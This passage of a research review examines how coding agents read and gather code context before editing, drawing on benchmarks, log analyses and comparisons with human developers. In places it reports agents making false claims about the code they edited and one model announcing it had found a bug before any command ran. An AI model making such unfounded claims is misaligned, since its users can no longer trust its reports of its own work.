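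In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze 234,760 tool calls from one user's two months of heavy Claude Code use, mostly on low-level systems software. Over that time, the agent went from reading several files per edit to about two.

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
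|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

benvanik describes edits that broke the surrounding code or landed between a comment and the function it described. An agent that had just read the file would be less likely to make the second mistake. The growing number of interruptions also suggests that the user was less happy with the work.

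The size of the fall is much less certain. The 6.2% in the first period represents 72 of only about 1,160 edits, while the last period has nearly 15,000 edits. benvanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. About a quarter of the requests in March came from helper agents, which the main agents started for jobs such as research and code review. If a helper read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis might have counted that as an edit to an unread file. The weekly ratio had also already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, both of which benvanik considers good.

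### Reasoning instead of looking

An agent can also delay an edit by reasoning about the code without reading more of it. This helps if the relevant code is already in context but the agent hasn't yet worked out what it does. The agent can't learn what an unread function contains this way, although reasoning may lead it to open the right file next.

Liu and colleagues report that reasoning without action is rare in Copilot, because sessions average almost as many model calls (40.6) as tool calls (43.6). But a model can reason at length within a single call before it uses a tool, and their data don't include reasoning tokens. They also found that 20.2% of turns involved no tools, though many of those may be answers to questions.

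benvanik's analysis blames the fall in reading on *shorter* reasoning. It estimates that the median block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month. Claude Code had stopped storing the full text of the reasoning by mid-March, so the analysis estimated the length from a signature attached to each block. The two had correlated closely (0.97) where both were available.

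Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the setting benvanik had noticed hid the reasoning from users without reducing it. But two other changes could have affected the length of the reasoning. On February 9, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it lowered the default effort level.

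Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" and said it was in effect from March 4 to April 7. It also described a bug introduced on March 26 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Neither Cherny's reply nor the update discusses reads per edit.

The lower default doesn't fit the dates very well, because in benvanik's logs the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before that change. The February 9 change fits better, but Anthropic's update doesn't list it among the causes of the complaints. The change also came with a new model, which might have read less for reasons unrelated to how long it reasoned.

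Even so, the agent in these logs read less as its reasoning got shorter. If it had been using reasoning as a substitute for reading, we would expect it to have read more.

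## Do agents fail because they missed relevant code?

An agent can wait a long time before its first edit and still never open the relevant code. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing the code an agent saw with the code its task required.

*ContextBench* makes this comparison for 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages. It draws the tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and favors those that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched many scattered files. For each task, experts spent about 40 minutes marking the code that a fix depends on (the "gold context") and left out anything that seemed unnecessary.

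To check that the marked code was sufficient, the researchers gave it to GPT-5 without the rest of the project and asked for five separate fixes. If any passed the tests, a second expert removed redundant code from the selection. If none did, two more experts in turn marked the code from scratch, and all three agreed on a final version. For the hardest tasks, the gold context may therefore be based only on the experts' judgment.

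Four models from 2025 attempted 500 of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a shell.

| Model | Recall, files | Recall, functions and classes | Recall, lines | Relevant code seen but not used | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 63.1% | 58.8% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 64.5% | 60.6% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 47.8% | 40.4% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
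| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 39.3% | 31.3% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

The two models with the highest line recall also resolved the most tasks, and *ContextBench* concludes that recall predicts success. But a stronger model may be better at both finding code and fixing it. GPT-5's results in different harnesses are more informative because the model stays the same. In Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of stages, GPT-5's recall for functions and classes was 32.8%, about half its recall in mini-SWE-agent, yet its resolve rate was 45.2%, just two points lower than in mini-SWE-agent. Either much of the missed code made no difference to the fix, or Agentless made up for it in some other way.

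### Seen but not used

Before submitting, each agent had to list the code it had used to write its fix. The "not used" column counts relevant code that appeared during the run but wasn't on this list. Some of that code may still have influenced the edit. For example, an agent might read a function's caller, correctly decide that it needed no change, and leave it off the list.

The benchmark's formulas also calculate recall from this final list, so the table understates how much relevant code the agents saw. If the "not used" figures refer to lines, GPT-5 saw about 74% of the relevant lines and Devstral 2 saw 72%. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many tasks. The large gap between the two models' line recall in the table may therefore come mostly from what they listed.

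Devstral 2's figures are doubtful for another reason. In one run, it sent 107 commands in a single response and, before the harness had run any of them, wrote that it had found the problem. *ContextBench* suggests that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that its training may not have suited the harness.

Individual runs show more clearly that agents sometimes miss code they need. In django-11138, Django ignored a time zone setting in projects with several databases, and the fix had to cover MySQL, SQLite and Oracle. An agent in OpenHands searched for an SQL function that only MySQL uses, which led it to the MySQL code, and it fixed only that. The edit was premature, because the agent had already listed the folders for the other two databases and could have opened the missing files with one command. It had also reproduced the bug in SQLite, which showed that the fix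 had to cover more than MySQL.

### The right place and the wrong fix

Kim and colleagues sorted failed runs by how far the agent got. They collected 16,758 runs of seven models in three harnesses, on SWE-bench Verified and on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each failed run went into the first of these classes that applied:

- **Missed the file:** the agent opened fewer than half of the files that the reference patch changes.
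- **Missed the function:** it displayed fewer than half of the functions that the reference patch changes.
- **Edited the wrong place:** it edited fewer than half of those functions.
- **Edited the right place wrongly:** it edited at least half of them, but its fix failed the tests.

The table shows the results for three of the models in SWE-agent, as shares of each model's failures.

| Model | Benchmark | Missed the file | Missed the function | Wrong place | Right place, wrong fix |
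|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | PolyBench Verified | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench Verified | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | PolyBench Verified | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | PolyBench Verified | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

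On SWE-bench Verified, the five most capable models edited the right place in 65 to 69% of their failures. On PolyBench Verified, however, the same models missed the right file or function in 58 to 68% of their failures. The programming languages may explain the difference, but PolyBench also uses different projects and kinds of task.

The miss rate also varies with the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-480B missed the function in 10.7% of its failures with SWE-agent and 40.3% with LiveSWEAgent, which offers only a shell. The model may have read less of each file through the shell. The researchers' software may also have recognized fewer functions in shell output, since it has to identify them from fragments of code.

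Kim and colleagues then examined the 914 SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that made a wrong edit in the right place. In about 40% of them, the agent reached the correct code and then abandoned or damaged its own work. On django-11848, for example, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It edited the right file twice. Its next two edits failed because it was working from an outdated version of the file and tried to replace text that its earlier edits had already removed. It then gave up on that file, and its final patch changed unrelated code for database migrations.

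In five runs, the agent wrote a fix identical to the reference patch and later overwrote it. When the researchers submitted those discarded fixes, all five passed the tests. The agent had enough information to write the fix, but perhaps not enough to recognize that it was correct.

### Counting only the code that changed

These classes are based only on the code that the reference patch changes, so they can hide missing context. If an agent edits the right function but breaks a caller it never read, the failure counts as a wrong fix in the right place.

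The 50% threshold is also generous. If a fix changes two files and the agent opens only one, the failure doesn't count as missing the file. With a 70% threshold, the share of GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent that count as a wrong fix in the right place falls from 68.1% to 55.8%, and the share that count as missing the file rises from 6.7% to 18.4%. A wrong fix in the right place is still the most common failure.

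A wider definition of relevant code changes the results much more. When Kim and colleagues added code one function call away from the patch, average file recall across all runs fell from 75.6% to 29.2%. Another 4,379 failures, about 42% of those they had classified, counted as missing the file. When they counted every function in the changed files as relevant, 94.5% of runs counted as missing the function. Those files contain 102 functions on average.

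These wider definitions include too much code, since even successful runs rarely cover all of it. But GPT-5 also listed, on average, only about 65% of the functions and classes that experts selected for *ContextBench*. That average includes tasks it solved, so it doesn't show how many of its failures were caused by the code it missed.

On SWE-bench Verified, counting only the changed code supports the conclusion that capable agents usually find the code they have to change. It doesn't show whether they have read enough to change it correctly.

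### Missing context or poor judgment?

The 12 small tasks that none of the 19 agents solved look like failures of judgment, since the best agent found the right file every time. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to "architectural judgment", mostly because the agent changed the wrong layer of the program. In one case, it edited the code that called a function when the bug was in the function itself. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or didn't know the right commands for TeX, a typesetting system.

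The category is broad, however. In django-10999, the agent seems to have applied a fix suggested in the bug report, while the reference patch redesigned the code. That looks more like a design disagreement than a mistake about layers.

The matplotlib bug described earlier, matplotlib-23476, is a better test. To write the reference fix for the doubled dots per inch, an agent has to know four things:

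1. Matplotlib doubles the value stored in `_dpi` on high-resolution screens.
2. It keeps the original value in `_original_dpi`.
3. When Python saves a figure, it calls a method named `__getstate__` to get the data to store.
4. That method passes on the doubled value.

The fix then takes three lines inside `__getstate__`. Reviewers for SWE-bench Verified estimated that the task would take less than 15 minutes.

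The agent had worked out the first point, and it opened `figure.py`, the file that contains `__getstate__`. Mehtiyev and Assunção don't report whether it displayed that method. Opening the file is weak evidence that it did, because such files usually contain many functions. If the agent never displayed `__getstate__`, it lacked context it could easily have found, since the bug appears when a user loads a saved figure and the saving code is an obvious place to check. If it read the method and still changed the display code, more reading would probably not have helped.

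The two explanations also overlap, because an agent chooses what to read based on what it thinks is wrong. Once this agent blamed the display code, it had little reason to study the saving code. Poor judgment can therefore cause an agent to miss relevant context, and a trajectory may show only that the context was missing.

To separate them, one could stop the run before the first edit, add `__getstate__` to the context, and see whether the agent still changes the display code. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to agents' written reasoning. They collected 400 runs of four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, used another model to check each factual claim against the project's code and documentation, and then traced the defects in each incorrect patch by hand.

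Of 188 incorrect patches, 127 had at least one defect that came from a false claim by the agent. In one run, the agent claimed that the code already handled every numbered e-mail field, but it handled only the first two. The researchers replayed such runs and corrected the claim just before the agent submitted. The agent then fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases but resolved the whole task in only 11.5%, often because other defects remained.

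The models were more often wrong about the existing code (13.5% of claims) than about what the task required (5.5%), so many wrong fixes in the right place probably come from misunderstanding the program. But Wang and colleagues don't separate false claims about functions the agent never opened from those about functions it had just read. False claims are also a poor warning sign of failure, since 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one.

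### When the task doesn't point to the code

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes in only one or two files, and the bug report often contains good clues to where those files are. Agents miss more relevant code when a task gives them less help.

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 much larger changes. Each task starts from a design proposal of about 5,000 words, and the developers' own change affects 65 files on average. The best agents, which ran Claude Opus 5, resolved 14% of the tasks. Agents failed most often because they didn't find all the code that had to change. But even agents that received a list of the files and a description of the interfaces resolved at most 34%, so they also failed for other reasons.

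Agents find even less of the relevant code when they have no bug report. *SWE-sweep* (2026) had four models look for bugs in 100 projects. Depending on the model, they opened at least one file that needed fixing for 23.4 to 38.5% of the known bugs and resolved 1.3 to 5.0%. Most bugs remained unresolved even when an agent had edited every file that needed fixing.

The design of the agent also affects where it fails. *BLAgent* (2026) examined 177 bugs that Agentless had failed to fix. In 10.7% of them, the right file was not among Agentless's top three choices, and in another 44.6%, it found the right file but not the right function. Agentless selects code before it starts writing the fix, so a bad selection carries through to the fix. Agents that can search again after a failed edit have a chance to recover.

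Even in an unfamiliar language, finding the right code can be easier than fixing it. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on AL, a language for business software. The largest class of failures, 44.3%, were patches that changed the right region but implemented the wrong fix.

### Code that changes during the run

An agent's context can also go out of date when someone else edits the project. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyzed real coding sessions and found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of them.

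To test how agents respond, the researchers built SWE-Touch, which edits the project while an agent is working on it. The edits look plausible but conflict with the task, and they average about seven lines. The researchers checked that even the reference patch would fail the tests if the edit stayed in place. When an agent reads or changes the relevant code, SWE-Touch makes the edit and sends a message presenting it as the user's work. It can do this up to three times per run.

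Nine models attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs in each condition. The conflicting edits lowered the average resolve rate by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3, while the older Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. When seven of the models received small, helpful edits instead, their average resolve rate fell by just 0.1 points, so the interruption itself did not cause the larger drop.

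Tan and colleagues then examined runs where a model failed with the user's edits on a task it had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The agents had received a message about the edits, so they probably didn't fail mainly because they were unaware of them. In a separate test on four models, the researchers made the same edits without telling the agents. Three of the four models did slightly better than when they were told.

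The agents may have kept the code because it came from the user. The benchmark's tests count keeping the code as a failure, though in a real project it might be sensible, and the best response could be to ask what the user intended. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced it with something that was also wrong.

Reading more after the edit did not reliably help. In a smaller sample of runs, Kimi K2.6 read code more than three times as often as GPT-5.5 after the last edit. It still removed or replaced the user's code in 80% of runs, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5. Across all models in that sample, 28% of the runs that acted against the edit still failed.

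## How much context does a correct edit need?

Capable agents often edit the right function and still get the fix wrong. One way to test whether they needed to see more code is to give a model a fixed selection of code instead of having it search. Sam-Bodden did this with the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose reference patches change more than one file, then dropped one because its reference patch failed its own tests.

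For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the bug report and the files that the reference patch changes. It got those files either in full, cut down to the code that needed editing, or cut down to that code plus outlines of the rest. The outlines listed classes and functions without their contents. Both shortened versions also kept code outside any function, such as imports.

| What the model saw | Tasks resolved (of 70) | Average context in tokens | Context tokens per resolved task |
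|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,400 | 93,700 |
| Code to edit, plus outlines of the rest | 23 | 8,600 | 26,300 |
| Code to edit only | 25 | 6,900 | 19,300 |

The outlines didn't help. Six tasks succeeded only without them, and four succeeded only with them. Before collecting any data, Sam-Bodden had registered a prediction that the outlines would help.

The saving in tokens is much more certain than the differences in tasks resolved, which are small enough to be noise. When Sam-Bodden repeated the shortest version with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero, it resolved 23 tasks instead of 25, and six of the 70 outcomes (9%) changed. Another version, which added a short list of the calls the edited functions make, resolved 26.

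The model also had one attempt and couldn't run anything, though it could retry if an edit didn't match the text of the file. An agent that can run tests might make better use of the surrounding code, or notice that it needs more. Every version contained only files that the reference patch changes, so the model never saw callers in other files. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading those callers would have helped with the 44 tasks that even the best version left unresolved.

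### Knowing where to edit

The two short versions also reveal where the fix goes. The whole files contain the same functions, but they don't mark them.

A context built with Sam-Bodden's method gives the agent a large hint. In django-11138, an agent fixed the time zone bug for MySQL but overlooked SQLite and Oracle. Such a context would have contained the functions for all three databases and almost nothing else.

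An agent can't stop reading as soon as it finds code that looks responsible for a bug. Sam-Bodden selected the code by looking at the answer, but an agent can only guess which code the correct fix will change, and it often has to read callers, similar functions and tests to check that guess. Once it has found the right place, it may be able to write the edit without any of that other code. Some of the reading that looks wasted afterward helped it rule out the wrong places.

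### Can a summary replace the code?

Sam-Bodden also tested whether a short description of some code could stand in for the code itself. The experiment used 15 classes from three Python projects, with three questions about how each class behaves. The questions came from the classes' tests, which the answering model never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 correctly from the source code, but only 4 from prose summaries. It made no difference whether Sonnet or a very small model had written the summaries. Sonnet did about as badly with function signatures and their documentation, answering 6 correctly.

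The summaries were about 170 tokens long, compared with 1,100 for the source, so longer summaries might do better. The choice of questions also matters. In a pilot whose questions came from the source text itself, the source scored 15 out of 15.

Harnesses such as Codex summarize long conversations to save space. If an agent has only a sentence or two about a function left in the summary, it should probably reread the function before editing it. Even the full source left 18 questions unanswered, partly because some answers depended on code outside the class.

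### Minimal and sufficient context

*Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (Jia, Barr and Mechtaev, 2026) defines code context as sufficient if a model that also has the bug report and the suspected location of the bug can use it to write a patch that passes the tests. A sufficient context is minimal if removing any one piece makes it insufficient. A task can have several minimal contexts, for example when either of two helper functions would do. Finding the smallest one would mean trying every combination of pieces, and 50 pieces of code have about a quadrillion (2^50) combinations.

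Jia and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. They took the code that Agentless had retrieved for a bug and tried different selections until one led to a working patch. They then removed files, functions and blocks of statements as long as at least half of the model's patches still passed. This worked for 3,157 of 10,000 tasks from a training dataset. On average, the model needed only 4.15 of 49.6 pieces. Data type definitions were the most likely to be necessary (39.2% were), and general utilities were the least likely (7.2%).

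These figures leave out the two-thirds of tasks for which the method found no working selection, and some of those may need much more code. They also depend on the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and another model might need more or less.

Jia and colleagues then trained a small model to make such selections without access to the answer, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Agentless chose the suspected location in every case, so these contexts, unlike Sam-Bodden's short versions, did not reveal where the reference patch goes.

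| Supporting code | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| Everything Agentless retrieved | 266 | 239 | 200 |
| The small model's selection, about a sixth as long | 289 | 261 | 210 |

If 9% of outcomes also change between identical runs here, 45 of the 500 tasks would change. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total would typically shift by about seven tasks. GPT-5.2's gain of 4 tasks from the full retrieved code could easily be noise, but its further gain of 23 from the shorter selection probably isn't.

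One of the bugs in this test was the matplotlib bug that none of Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents had fixed. The minimal context for it included a line that divides the figure's dots per inch by the screen's pixel ratio. With that line, the model worked out the original value and fixed the bug, even though the context didn't mention `_original_dpi`, the attribute that the reference patch uses. Two other compression tools had removed the line, and the model failed to fix the bug with either.

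In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions from retrieved text. They call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require running tests or knowing the right answer, so a system could check its context before it responds. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether the context was sufficient on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

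When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, though they were still right 35 to 62% of the time. Retrieved text also made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. These are old models and the task wasn't coding, but an agent that has opened a few related files could become overconfident in the same way.

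Context can be sufficient under both definitions and still lead to an incorrect edit. Django's `floatformat` function met both because it was enough to write the accepted fix, but that fix made the filter crash on zeros.

### When a search tool chooses the code

In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) tested how well a model fixes code without being told where to edit. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, a search tool picked 12 snippets of code, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt, without tools, to write a fix from them.

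| What the 12 snippets included | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No file that the reference patch changes | 60 | 15.0% |
| Such a file, but not all the lines to change | 359 | 37.3% |
| All the lines to change | 78 | 67.9% |

Bugs that are easy to find may also be easy to fix, so the benefit of seeing the right lines is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The model may also have relied on memory for some of the successes in the top two rows, since it had to quote the exact text it was replacing.

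Changing how the tool filled the 12 places gave the more convincing result. With one snippet each from about 12 files, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 39.2% of tasks. With several snippets each from about five files, it resolved 46.8%, even though the right file was missing more often. In a fixed space, an irrelevant snippet does harm by taking the place of a useful one. The narrower selection included lines that had to change in 35.6% of tasks, compared with 21.0% for the broader one.

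The narrow selection isn't always better. With a plain keyword search, the broad selection did slightly better, 37.2% against 34.0%, because additional snippets from the same file rarely contained the right lines. When Claude Sonnet 5 got the same kinds of selection but could open any file, it resolved 65.9% with the broad one and 64.5% with the narrow one, which is no detectable difference. An agent that can read freely can presumably make up for a poor selection, although the change of model complicates the comparison.

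Better starting context can still help such an agent. *DeepDiscovery* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that follows links between files, including links through configuration files that a text search tends to miss, and gives the agent a package of about 6,000 tokens. Replacing the starting context of an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 with this package raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 70.4% to 78.6%. The agent solved 43 tasks it had failed before and failed two it had solved.

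They also describe an agent that had to change how a payment system retries failed requests. It read whole files, used 28,500 tokens and still found only three of the five relevant files. It then changed the delay between retries and broke a rule against duplicate payment records. A test for that rule was in one of the files it hadn't opened.

### Does surplus context make models less accurate?

Outside coding agents, several experiments have found that models do worse as their input grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports performance drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models on math, question answering and coding, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000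 tokens, though Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 points and one model lost nothing. *CL-bench* (2026) also found that every model it tested did worse with longer contexts, but that may be because its longer contexts belong to harder tasks.

The kind of extra context may matter more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added neutral filler to retrieval tasks, and four of five models stayed 97 to 100% accurate. Accuracy fell when the added text competed with the relevant passage for the model's attention. This doesn't refute the 2025 result, because the models had at most 3 billion parameters and finding a fact is easier than reasoning with it. But large codebases are full of competing material, such as several versions of a method with the same name. Meng (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, found something similar in code review. A model wrote the best reviews with one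 earlier review as an example, and adding more could make its reviews worse because the examples were redundant or conflicting.

Jia and colleagues describe a case where a little context was worse than none. The model had to make a Django form set a maximum length on its username field. It did this correctly with the full retrieved code and with no supporting code. Two compression tools cut the retrieved code to little more than a function that checks whether a field is hidden. Given that code, the model copied the condition into its fix, and the tests failed.

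In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) put every file that needed changing into a prompt of 64,000 tokens and asked for a fix in one attempt. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% of 100 tasks and GPT-5-nano none, although GPT-5-nano resolved 31% when it worked as an agent. Prompt length is only part of the explanation, because both models are small, the agent could try things out, and many of the failed patches had the wrong format. Sam-Bodden switched to a simpler format because seven of nine patches written directly by a model would not apply in early testing.

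Other tests on code suggest that surplus context does little damage. Adkins and Trapaidze gave Qwen3.6-27B either 4 or 40 snippets, each from a different file. It resolved 43 tasks with 4 snippets and 44 with 40, so the extra 36 files barely helped but did no measurable harm. With several snippets per file, it resolved 67 tasks with 4 snippets and 90 with 40.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. For the models tested, extra code seems most likely to cause a wrong edit when it resembles the relevant code, suggests a wrong fix, or takes up limited context space needed for something useful.

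### What surplus reading costs

*SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that 76.1% of the tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs came from reading files and folders, compared with 12.1% from running programs and 11.8% from editing.

Reading a file also uses more tokens than the file contains, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If an agent opens an unnecessary 2,000-token file at step 10 of a 50-step run, the model processes it in each of the 40 remaining steps, for a total of 80,000 tokens. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the added cost.

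*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from editing to try to keep surplus code away from the main model. The main agent runs on GPT-5 and has two helpers that run on the cheaper GPT-5-mini. To read a file, the main agent describes what it is looking for to a "viewer", which returns only the relevant parts, on average 39.7% of what was requested. To change a file, it describes the change to an "editor", which writes the exact edit. The table shows averages over three runs of SWE-bench Verified.

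| Setup | Resolve rate | Cost of 500 tasks | Edits without format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 69.9% | $243.70 | 93.4% |
| With the viewer only | 70.3% | $225.00 | 94.3% |
| With the editor only | 71.3% | $268.30 | 96.1% |
| With both | 72.0% | $200.10 | 96.9% |

The full system resolved 2.1 percentage points more tasks and cost 17.9% less. The viewer, which removes surplus code, added only 0.4 points by itself, and most of the improvement appeared when the editor took over formatting edits. This is fairly good evidence that surplus code made GPT-5 more expensive to run without making it much less accurate.

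The editor alone raised costs because the main agent viewed files 7.78 times per task instead of 5.78. With the viewer, the additional reading cost little. However, the viewer returns only what the main agent asks about, so it may leave out code the edit needs. Zhang and colleagues instruct the viewer to return complete functions with a few surrounding lines, and the main agent can ask again.

Developers also give agents context through files such as `AGENTS.md`, which describe a project and its rules. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that these files raised costs by over 20% on average without significantly changing the share of tasks that agents completed. General overviews of a project didn't help. Agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to search and test more, and this accounted for some of the extra cost. *Do Context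 Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs by two agents, but with only 17 tasks it could have missed a difference of several points.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the total saving was about 9 cents per task, from 49 cents to 40. That adds up for a company that runs agents thousands of times a day. But for a single change to important code, 9 cents is trivial next to the cost of a bug like Django's crash on zeros, so an agent that is unsure whether a file matters should usually open it.

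## How does agents' exploration differ from developers'?

Opening one more file is usually easy for an agent, while it takes a developer time and attention, and that alone could lead them to explore code differently. But no published study seems to have recorded developers and coding agents navigating the same codebase in a comparable format. Any account of how they differ has to combine separate studies of different tasks, so most of it is inference. The existing direct comparisons cover other kinds of work.

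### People and agents on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people with 2025 agents on 16 tasks, such as analyzing data or designing a web page. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three per task, and recorded their every mouse and keyboard action. They also collected 64 agent runs. People averaged 981 actions and agents 34, but an agent can write a whole file in one action, so the researchers used a language model to group actions that shared a goal into steps.

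When the work was divided into broad steps, people and agents shared 83% of them, almost always in the same order. When it was divided more finely, agents matched only 34.9% of the steps in which people used programs and 7.1% of the rest, because the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even graphic design. People also reread their instructions partway through long tasks, but the agents did not. An agent's instructions normally stay in its context, so it may have less need to reread them.

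*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on seven contests from Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. It used 430 histories of people's work and 31 runs of two agents, Codex and MLEvolve, both using GPT-5.4 mini. People made a major change of direction in 25% of their edits, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve. In 9% of the versions where this was possible, the best human competitors returned to an approach they had abandoned, and 78% of those returns led to a better score than the approach had reached before. Codex returned to an abandoned approach once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

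Some of this difference comes from the setup. People worked for weeks, while the agents worked for twelve hours. People could also return to old versions saved on Kaggle, while Codex worked in a single folder with no saved history. MLEvolve builds a tree of solutions, and Yan and colleagues treated each branch as a separate run, so they may have missed cases where MLEvolve went back to an earlier solution and started a new branch. The histories contain only saved versions of code, so they don't show what people or agents read.

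*Follow-up Attention* (2022) compares the eye movements of 25 developers answering questions about code with language models' attention weights, which determine how much each piece of text affects the output. Both concentrated on similar parts of the code, though the models' answers were less accurate. The 2022 models were given the code, so the study doesn't show which code a model would open on its own.

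### Choosing the next place to look

In the developer studies described earlier, people searched for a likely name and then followed references from one piece of code to the next. Agents seem to rely more on search. In a pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an agent had a tool that showed which functions call each other, but on 20 SWE-bench tasks it mostly used `grep`, a plain text search. It may still have followed some calls, since searching for a function's name also finds the code that calls it.

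A text search works only if the searcher guesses the words the project uses. The developers Ko and colleagues studied often guessed wrong, and models have the same problem. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small models to find relevant files, either with `grep` or with a tool that finds code matching a description of what it should do. Training penalized extra turns in both cases, but the models learned to finish in about two searches with the second tool and kept needing more with `grep`.

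### Does cheap search change how agents forage?

Developers spend much of their time moving between pieces of code, while an agent can see lines from many files with a single text search. The marginal value theorem therefore implies that agents should skim many files and read few closely.

Some agents do search this way. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that use a shell to answer questions from large document collections. Of their shell commands, 56.2% ran a search and kept only the first few lines of output, and another 20.6% fed the results of one search into a second, narrower one. The agents read particular documents only after narrowing the search.

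Evidence from code is more mixed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* examines 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified and finds that agents in mini-SWE-agent often read a large region of code and then reread part of it, partly to get line numbers, which shell commands such as `cat` don't print.

Short reads are also weak evidence that an agent is weighing one file against another. The agent may have learned from its training data that long outputs waste space, or its harness may limit output length. A better test would restrict how often the agent can open files, for example by allowing fewer tool calls, and check whether it then reads more of each file, but none of these studies did this.

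### Building foraging theory into a model

Other researchers have used the theory to design systems. *PatchScout* (2026) presents a program that collects web pages on a chosen topic and follows a rule close to the marginal value theorem. It leaves an information patch, here a group of linked pages, when the share of relevant pages falls below the average for the earlier ones. In another version, it leaves when the unexplored links look less promising than that average. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a web agent that compares the estimated values of searching and browsing, and gives a lower value to pages that have proved to be dead ends.

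Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, put foraging into a model's training. Their system, InForage, learns to answer questions by searching the web, and gets a reward after each attempt:

R = β^max(0, T − 2) × (outcome + α × gain)

T is the number of steps, "outcome" is the score for the final answer, and "gain" is the largest share of the necessary documents that the model had found at any point. α is the weight on gain, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the reward for each step after the second. Unlike the marginal value theorem, this formula rewards a correct answer, so the model has a reason to stop searching and answer. Qian and Liu report that InForage beat the methods they compared it with on several question sets.

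The formula can also reward a lucky guess. The table shows four invented attempts, with α set to 0.4 and β to 0.95.

| Steps | Necessary documents found | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half | Correct | 1.20 |
| 6 | All | Correct | 1.14 |
| 6 | All | Wrong | 0.33 |
| 2 | Half | Wrong | 0.20 |

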